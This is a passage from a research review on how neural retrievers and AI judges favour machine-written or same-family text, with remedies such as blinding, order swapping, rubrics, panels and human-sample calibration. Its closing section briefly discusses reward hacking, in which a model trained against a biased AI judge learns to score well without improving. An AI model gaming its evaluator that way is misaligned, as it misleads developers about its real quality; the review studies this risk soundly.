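Dai and colleagues suggested two main explanations. Retrievers and chatbots have similar architectures and learn from similar text, so a retriever might match machine writing with a query more easily. Machine text also has low perplexity under BERT, the kind of language model many retrievers are built on, which means that BERT can predict its words easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the second explanation in *Perplexity Trap*, arguing that a document's predictability causes retrievers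 to overrate it.

### The same retrievers with different training

The neural retrievers in those first tests had also been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested whether this training caused the preference for machine text. They took four retrievers that had not yet learned from human relevance labels and compared versions trained on MS MARCO, on the human documents from Dai's collections, and on Llama 2's rewrites of those documents.

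These are the preference gaps on the Wikipedia collection, in percentage points. A plus sign means the machine version came first more often than the human one.

| Retriever | Before | MS MARCO | Human documents | Machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | −3.9 | +6.6 | −27.1 | +14.6 |
| E5 | −13.5 | +2.1 | −8.7 | +1.1 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | +14.1 | −0.7 | −7.6 | −4.6 |
| AugTriever, "All" version | +17.8 | +0.5 | −5.0 | +0.6 |

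In the "before" column, two of the four neural retrievers favoured machine text and two favoured human text, which is good evidence that such systems have no built-in preference for machine text. Training on human Wikipedia documents made all four prefer human text. The same kind of training on the scientific abstracts had mixed results.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text. On the Wikipedia collection, Contriever and E5 shifted that way, but the two AugTriever models started with a strong preference for machine text and lost nearly all of it. On the abstracts, all four models favoured machine text after the training, by 3 to 7 points.

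Three of the MS MARCO versions had also become much worse at searching. Before the training, E5 ranked one of the two correct Wikipedia documents first for 53% of queries, but afterwards it did so for only 25%. A retriever that rarely finds the right document can't have a large gap, so these small values are hard to interpret. Contriever is better evidence because its publicly released MS MARCO version, which the researchers used, searched better than the original and still switched from favouring human text to favouring machine text.

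The last two columns make the cleanest comparison because the training queries and the documents' meaning were the same and only the wording differed. All four retrievers leaned further toward machine text after training on the rewrites than after training on the originals, and all four did so on the abstracts too. However, the retrievers were trained on the collections they later searched, so they may have learned the wording of particular documents rather than a general preference for one kind of writing.

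Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation. They attached a word-predicting component from BERT to each retriever to calculate how predictable each passage was to that retriever. If predictability drove the rankings, the more predictable version of a passage should usually have received the higher relevance score. It did so about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for the original Contriever on the abstracts. The result does not support the explanation, though the perplexities may be inaccurate because the component was trained to work with BERT's embeddings rather than a retrained retriever's.

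### How style becomes a shortcut

MS MARCO consists of human writing, but training on it could still teach a retriever to prefer machine text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, propose that the relevant passages in such collections differ in style from the rest. A retriever can then raise its training score by learning the style as well as the subject.

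They show that under this kind of training the ideal score has two parts:

score = match in meaning + log(share of positives with this style ÷ share of negatives with this style)

The shares are for passages with the same content and the same query. As an invented example, suppose the query is "how long to boil an egg". People have mostly marked tidy, self-contained paragraphs as relevant, while the negatives include rambling forum posts about eggs. If 80% of the positives and 40% of the negatives are tidy, the style part of the score is:

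- log(0.8 ÷ 0.4) = +0.69 for a tidy passage
- log(0.2 ÷ 0.6) = −1.10 for an untidy one

Suppose a forum post gives the correct boiling time and a chatbot rewrites it neatly without changing the facts. The rewrite scores 1.79 points higher and outranks the original, even though the retriever was trained without any machine text. If 80% of the negatives had also been tidy, both logarithms would be zero and the advantage would disappear.

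Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, demonstrated such a shortcut with a meaningless marker. They put "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. In a test where half of the relevant documents had the marker, the trained retrievers ranked those without it lower, while BM25 did not. Retrievers trained with the marker on half of the relevant documents and half of the others didn't learn the shortcut.

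The way people build these collections can accidentally create similar patterns. In one collection, annotators wrote queries from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so the relevant passages were mostly clear introductions. Valentini and colleagues found that widely used retrievers had trouble finding relevant passages that were fragmentary or niche. Their evidence from real collections is correlational, and they didn't compare human with machine text.

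Huang and colleagues made that comparison with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection. The other eight had mixed preferences. Machine rewrites in these collections were usually shorter than the originals, so the researchers also tested longer rewrites. The preference weakened, but the five retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of their 70 pairings with collections.

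They then trained three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO. Their measure is the difference between the human and machine shares of the top five results, with higher places counting for more. When tested on MS MARCO itself, Contriever's gap in favour of human text shrank from 0.280 to 0.012, and SimCSE's went from 0.384 in favour of human text to 0.053 in favour of machine text. Across all the collections, 34 of 42 gaps moved toward machine text. The other eight had already favoured machine text and became smaller, as with the AugTriever models. Training on MS MARCO therefore seems to move retrievers toward a modest preference for machine text, whether they first favoured human or machine text.

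Relevant passages in MS MARCO did resemble machine rewrites in having lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the texts they were compared with. In the embeddings, the change from a human passage to its machine rewrite also pointed partly in the same direction as the change from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one. But the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in size, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. An effect that small could still decide which of two versions of a passage ranks higher, but most of the shortcut probably lies in features of style that nobody has yet identified.

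### Changing the negatives

If the egg example's explanation is right, the preference should shrink when the negatives are as tidy as the positives. Huang and colleagues tested this by training retrievers on the same MS MARCO queries with different negatives. The simplest way to get tidy negatives is to use passages that people marked as relevant to some other query.

| Negatives in training | Average preference for machine text |
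|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other queries | 0.023 |
| Passages relevant to other queries, chosen by BM25 to resemble the query | 0.023 |
| Passages relevant to other queries, plus a similar passage from the whole collection | 0.097 |
| Only a similar passage from the whole collection | 0.109 |

The second row controls for the difficulty of the negatives. Negatives that resemble the query are harder to tell from positives, but they did not increase the preference when they came from the relevant passages. The larger preferences in the last two rows were therefore due to the source of the negatives, as the style explanation predicts, and not to their difficulty.

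The fall from 0.097 to 0.023 overstates the improvement somewhat, because preferences in opposite directions on different collections partly cancel out. When the researchers ignored direction, the preference fell by about half. Search quality also fell slightly.

They also reduced the preference without retraining. They calculated the average change in the embeddings from human originals to machine rewrites, then removed that component from every document's embedding. This left between 13% and 68% of the original preference, depending on the retriever. This result is less informative about the cause, since removing the difference between human and machine text should reduce the preference wherever it came from.

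Xion and Nejdl found that training on their Wikipedia collection, which comes from Natural Questions, moved retrievers toward human text. But when Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, it favoured machine text on all 14 collections, by an average of 0.263. The choice of negatives may explain part of the difference, and Xion and Nejdl's retrievers may also have become familiar with the human documents they later searched. Whatever the reason, the human origin of a training collection isn't enough to predict which preference a retriever will learn.

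### Rating a passage and using it for an answer

Search results increasingly go to chatbots rather than people. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using passages that a search system has found. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models favour their own passages in that setting. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrote 1,000 human passages from each of two collections, then rated the originals and rewrites from 1 to 5. They used one prompt to rate each passage's quality, including its style, and another to rate its suitability for answering a particular question. The table shows how much higher each model rated its own rewrites than the human originals.

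| Model and collection | Quality | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | +0.24 | +0.56 |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | +0.37 | +0.23 |

When GPT-3.5 rated suitability, its preference was no longer statistically significant. Llama 2's preference remained, and it more than doubled on Natural Questions. Some of that increase comes from suitability scores being more spread out, but asking about suitability did not remove Llama 2's preference. GPT-3.5 also rated Llama 2's rewrites at least as highly as its own, so when it rated quality, it preferred machine text in general.

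When the models had to answer from two passages, authorship mattered little. If the passages were equally accurate, each model chose its own rewrite over the human original between 41% and 59% of the time. If the human passage was correct and the model's own was false, the model followed the human one 67% to 81% of the time. The title of the published version, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Fact-Centric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the claim to fact-centric tasks.

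This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, whose models mostly followed machine passages even when these led to wrong answers. How closely the passages fit the question probably explains much of the disagreement. Tan's machine passages were written for the question, while Chen's were rewrites of human passages by a model that hadn't seen it. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write passages from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 favoured them 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, though Llama 2 showed no such consistent preference.

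However, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that when models cite sources for their answers, they can favour passages labelled as human-written.

### Could AI judges learn the same shortcut?

The retrieval experiments show that an evaluator trained on human choices about human text can learn to favour machine text. The same could happen to an AI judge, because companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. If people usually choose the more polished answer, a model could learn to treat polish as quality and apply that standard to essays or résumés.

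Shared training data could also explain why models from different developers have similar preferences. Valentini and colleagues studied three retrievers with overlapping training data and estimated the relevance each would assign to a document without any query. The estimates for different retrievers had correlations of 0.49 to 0.69. Żatuchin found comparable agreement among five chatbots choosing products and papers, though nobody has traced it to their training data.

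This explanation still applies to AI judges only by analogy, because none of these studies retrained a chatbot. Most of the retrievers also process each document separately and without instructions, while an AI judge can read two texts together and follow a list of criteria. Chen's results suggest that the criteria can matter a good deal for some models. The closest evidence on chatbots is Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that training barely increased two small models' preference for predictable stories, but they didn't test polish in general.

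Researchers could test directly whether AI judges learn the same shortcut as retrievers by training two copies of one model on people's choices between answers. In the first copy's training data, the chosen and rejected answers would be equally polished, while in the second's, the chosen answers would usually be more polished. If AI judges do learn the shortcut, the second copy should favour machine work more than the first.

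## Using AI judges where people and machines compete

Suppose a magazine uses an AI judge to score 1,000 essays, some by people and some by machines. The magazine can't retrain the judge, but it can change what it shows the judge, what it asks, and how it uses the scores. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on machine-written text, so the results are better evidence about position bias, own-model preference and same-family preference than about a preference for machine work in general.

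### Hidden authors and swapped order

Hiding who wrote a text takes almost no effort, and the evidence for doing it is good, since swapping the labels on Queneau's and GPT-4's texts changed the models' choices by 34 points. The magazine should remove names, statements about AI use and leftover chatbot phrases, though any preference for the prose itself will remain.

If the judge compares essays in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, with rates ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

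Random errors alone can't easily explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. If the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, the winner changes with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)² when the answers are swapped. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. A magazine that finds a rate like Gemma's should use a different judge.

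Even when a judge sees both orders, position bias can hide real preferences, as with the product listings. Awuni and colleagues measured a same-family preference of 6.7 points across all pairs and 21.1 points across pairs with consistent verdicts. Qwen contributed many more of the consistent pairs than Gemma did, so the higher figure isn't a corrected estimate. Where the result matters, people could judge the pairs whose verdicts changed with the order.

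### Matching length and style

A word limit for all entrants is an easy way to reduce length bias. Rewriting every entry in the same style does more to reduce bias. In earlier experiments, such rewriting removed more than half of two Llama judges' measured bias, and cutting ideas down to their main points reduced some scorers' preference for machine ideas.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the style of answers only partly reduced judges' bias toward their "student" models, which are trained on text by the judge or a related model. Its leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that two judges give that student. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini judges, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Changing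 only the wording reduced the score less. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias toward its students.

If a model rewrites the human essays in a mixed competition, the judge scores machine prose in both groups, and the human writers lose whatever was good about their phrasing. Rewriting therefore makes sense when the judge should assess ideas or facts, but not when the writing is part of the competition.

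### Specific criteria

Answers to precise questions should depend less on taste than answers to a general question about quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested criteria that a program could verify, such as whether an answer avoided commas or whether code passed a particular test. Among answers that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

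Even these criteria did not remove self-preference. On the programming problems, eight of 12 judges wrongly passed their own code significantly more often than unrelated models' code. GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often. Because 97% of its verdicts were right overall, this ratio probably compares two fairly low error rates. On the instruction-following task, the effect was statistically significant for only two judges.

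On that task, judges showed much less self-preference when they scored separate criteria than when they chose between two answers, but not clearly less than when they gave one overall score. Asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason more didn't reduce their self-preference. On medical answers with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself an advantage of about 4 points out of 100. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

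Pombal, Rei and Martins also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias. For essays, this could mean dropping originality or voice and keeping spelling. The judge would be fairer but would ignore much of what the magazine wants. Where a program can check a criterion, it is safer to use the program.

### Five choices instead of one

The correction method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* breaks a comparison into smaller ones:

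1. Show the judge two answers, A and B.
2. Have it choose A or B separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.
3. Give the comparison to the answer that wins at least three of the five.
4. Swap the answers and repeat.
5. Count a firm win only if the same answer wins both times.

Yang and colleagues expected this to stop one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, from influencing the whole verdict. They tried it on the four models with the largest positive self-preference, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. The judges remained about as good as before at recognising clearly better answers. Asking for an explanation before the verdict worked less well and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

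Most of the improvement came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. That implies the other three models' bias fell by only about 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The paper also describes its baseline in two ways, once as a choice between two answers and once as a separate score for each, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the five questions.

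The method could even strengthen a preference for machine prose. If a judge picks the machine essay 60% of the time on each of the five qualities, and the five choices are independent, the machine essay wins on at least three qualities 68% of the time. The experiment couldn't detect this effect because it included no human writing.

### Family ties on a panel

A panel of models from different developers might balance out each judge's preference for models in its own family. Measuring that preference as how much more a judge supports its own family than other families mixes bias with quality, because every judge tends to support a strong family. By this measure, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi had almost none, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

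Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge. They report the share of comparisons each family won, counting ties as half. No judge rated its own answers.

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points |
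| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) This is good evidence that these models prefer text from their own family, and it also fits the familiarity explanation. A judge typically gave each word fragment a probability of about 50% if its own family had written the text and 25% if another family had. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61%, though some other quality of the text could affect both predictability and the verdict.

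Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, found a similar pattern in 19,000 short medical answers. Four of five models marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 points. In five of six comparisons, models also marked a related model's answers correct more often than judges from other families did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. These figures are weaker evidence of favouritism because they aren't adjusted for each judge's general leniency, so a model that marked everybody's answers generously would also appear to favour itself.

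It can be hard to tell from a model's name which other models it is related to. Li and colleagues trained small "student" models on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the students' answers. The average leakage score, which measures how much judges favour their own students, was 23.6%. This would happen if each judge gave its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other judge gave that student 38%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the models that had written the training data, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when paired with each other, so the effect isn't universal.

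A varied panel can reduce these preferences. When Pombal, Rei and Martins replaced GPT-5's verdicts on code with the majority vote of five model families, the ratio fell from about 20 to about 4. On the instruction-following task, the panel made no clear difference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 models they tested favoured their own image captions, and they reduced this preference with a weighted combination of models. But their method standardises the scores, which would remove a preference shared by all the models, so it can't show whether the combination favours machine captions in general.

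### Preferences the whole panel shares

Averaging can't remove a preference that every judge has. Suppose five judges all add 0.8 points to machine essays and also have individual leanings of +0.3, +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The individual leanings cancel out, but the panel still adds 0.8 points. Because the judges agree, the result may look more trustworthy than it is. Żatuchin's reanalysis found that five models from different developers shared a preference for the same machine-written product descriptions.

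Panels also share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral to another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number of independent judges that the panel is worth is

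effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

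Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings, because people disagreed about many of the items. The task also had nothing to do with authorship. Still, the shared errors are a good reason to doubt that nine AI judges give nine independent opinions on an essay. Philipp and colleagues found that their best five-model panel agreed with physicians no better than the best single model did. In the Rwandan study, fitting a jury to human scores brought only a small gain. A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, or when the judges' biases differ.

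### Correcting the scores with a human sample

People can supply the missing comparison by scoring some of the work. Suppose the magazine has 500 human essays and 500 machine essays, all scored by the AI judge out of 10. It then picks 50 of each at random, and people score them without knowing the authors. These invented results show how the correction works:

| | Machine essays | Human essays | Preference gap |
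|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, all 1,000 | 7.9 | 6.7 | +1.2 |
| AI judge, sample of 100 | 8.0 | 6.7 | +1.3 |
| People, same 100 | 6.6 | 6.1 | +0.5 |

On the sample, the people's gap is 0.8 points smaller than the AI judge's. Applying this difference to the full set gives

corrected gap = 1.2 + (0.5 − 1.3) = +0.4

This estimates the gap that the same people would have found if they had scored all 1,000 essays.

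The sample adds uncertainty. Suppose that, within each kind of essay, the difference between the people's and the AI judge's scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the correction is then 1.2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.24. The 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.87, so the people might have had no preference.

If the people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their 100 scores alone would give a standard error of 0.30. The correction is as precise as about 156 human scores, so it saves roughly a third of the human scoring. The saving depends on how closely the AI judge's scores correlate with the people's. If the AI judge's standard deviation is 1.0, the figures above imply a correlation of about 0.6. With a correlation below a third, the correction would be less precise than the human scores alone. Some of the judges of creative writing discussed earlier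 had correlations around that level. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The magazine knows who wrote each essay, at least when it calculates the gaps.
- The sample is random within each kind. Picking the essays on which the AI judge seems most wrong would exaggerate the correction.
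- People and the AI judge use the same scale and criteria, and the AI judge doesn't change between the sample and the full set.
- The raters represent the people whose opinion matters. The interval above covers the choice of essays but not the choice of raters. If another panel's gap would typically differ by 0.3 points, the margin of error grows from 0.47 to about 0.75.

A new model or a new kind of essay would need a new sample.

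Subtracting 0.8 points from every machine essay would correct the average but not the individual scores, because the AI judge may have overrated one essay by 2 points and another not at all. It would also penalise essays for their origin and leave the magazine unsure how to adjust the scores of work that a person and a chatbot wrote together. It would be better to have the AI judge make a generous shortlist and let people choose the winners from it. People should also read some of the rejected essays, since a biased shortlist can exclude good work before anyone sees it.

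There is some direct evidence for correcting with human judgements. Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4 and people had already chosen the better one. They compared GPT-4's mistakes in favour of its students with its mistakes against them. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with an instruction, 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before its verdict, and 7.3 with an adjustment based on a separate set of examples. The researchers call these results preliminary, and their adjustment differs from the one above.

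### When people are the biased judges

The calibration treats the people's preference gap as correct and replaces the AI judge's lean toward machine essays (*a* in the notation used at the start) with the people's own lean (*h*).

Correcting the AI judge's scores to match human scores can make the result less accurate. Suppose the machine essays are better by 0.9 points, the AI judge adds 0.3, and human judges subtract 0.5. The AI judge's gap of 1.2 is 0.3 points too high, but the corrected gap of 0.4 is 0.5 points too low. These biases would produce exactly the same data as in the table.

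Human bias toward human work is a realistic concern. Experts may mark down prose because they recognise a chatbot's style, and clinicians may favour advice from colleagues. Hiding the author's identity doesn't rule out this bias if judges can still recognise the style.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the competition. If the magazine wants essays that its readers enjoy, their preferences are the right standard, even if they dislike the habits of machine writing. For code, medical advice or job applicants, the aim is good results rather than pleasing the raters. Tests can show whether code works, and an employer can eventually find out how well its recruits perform, though only for the people it hired. These outcomes take longer to collect and can have their own biases, but they don't depend on the same first impressions.

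Where no such outcome exists, the most honest approach is to report both preference gaps alongside the corrected one.

### Judges as training signals

Companies also use AI judges to train models. A model writes several answers, the judge picks or scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. If the judge favours machine-like prose, the model could learn to write more of it, even where people see no improvement.

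A small preference could have a large effect. In a common form of this training, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose half of a model's answers have a polished chatbot style, and the judge gives those answers an extra 0.2 points for the style alone. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of the polished style rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share rises to 88%. Real training only approximates this result.

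After a model has learned to predict text, further training makes its writing more recognisably machine-like. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this further training by having both versions continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the texts written before the training and 98.5% of those written after it. But the training can include human-written examples and people's choices as well as AI judges' scores, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

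Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on judges. They trained a model on human-written answers, then trained it further on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when models learned directly from GPT-4o's or Gemini's own text. This suggests that a judge can pass on some of its individual preferences through its choices alone, though the result comes from one small model and two judges. The leakage score compares one judge with the other, so it can't detect preferences they share.

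The idea that AI judges are pushing models further toward a shared machine style is therefore still conjecture. Pombal, Rei and Martins expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better, but they did not test this. To isolate the judge's role, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on people's choices between answers and another copy on an AI judge's choices between the same answers, then compare how the two copies write.

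Until then, developers can at least avoid evaluating a model with the judge used to train it, or with a closely related one. The model's scores would rise whether its writing had improved or had only moved closer to the judge's preferences.
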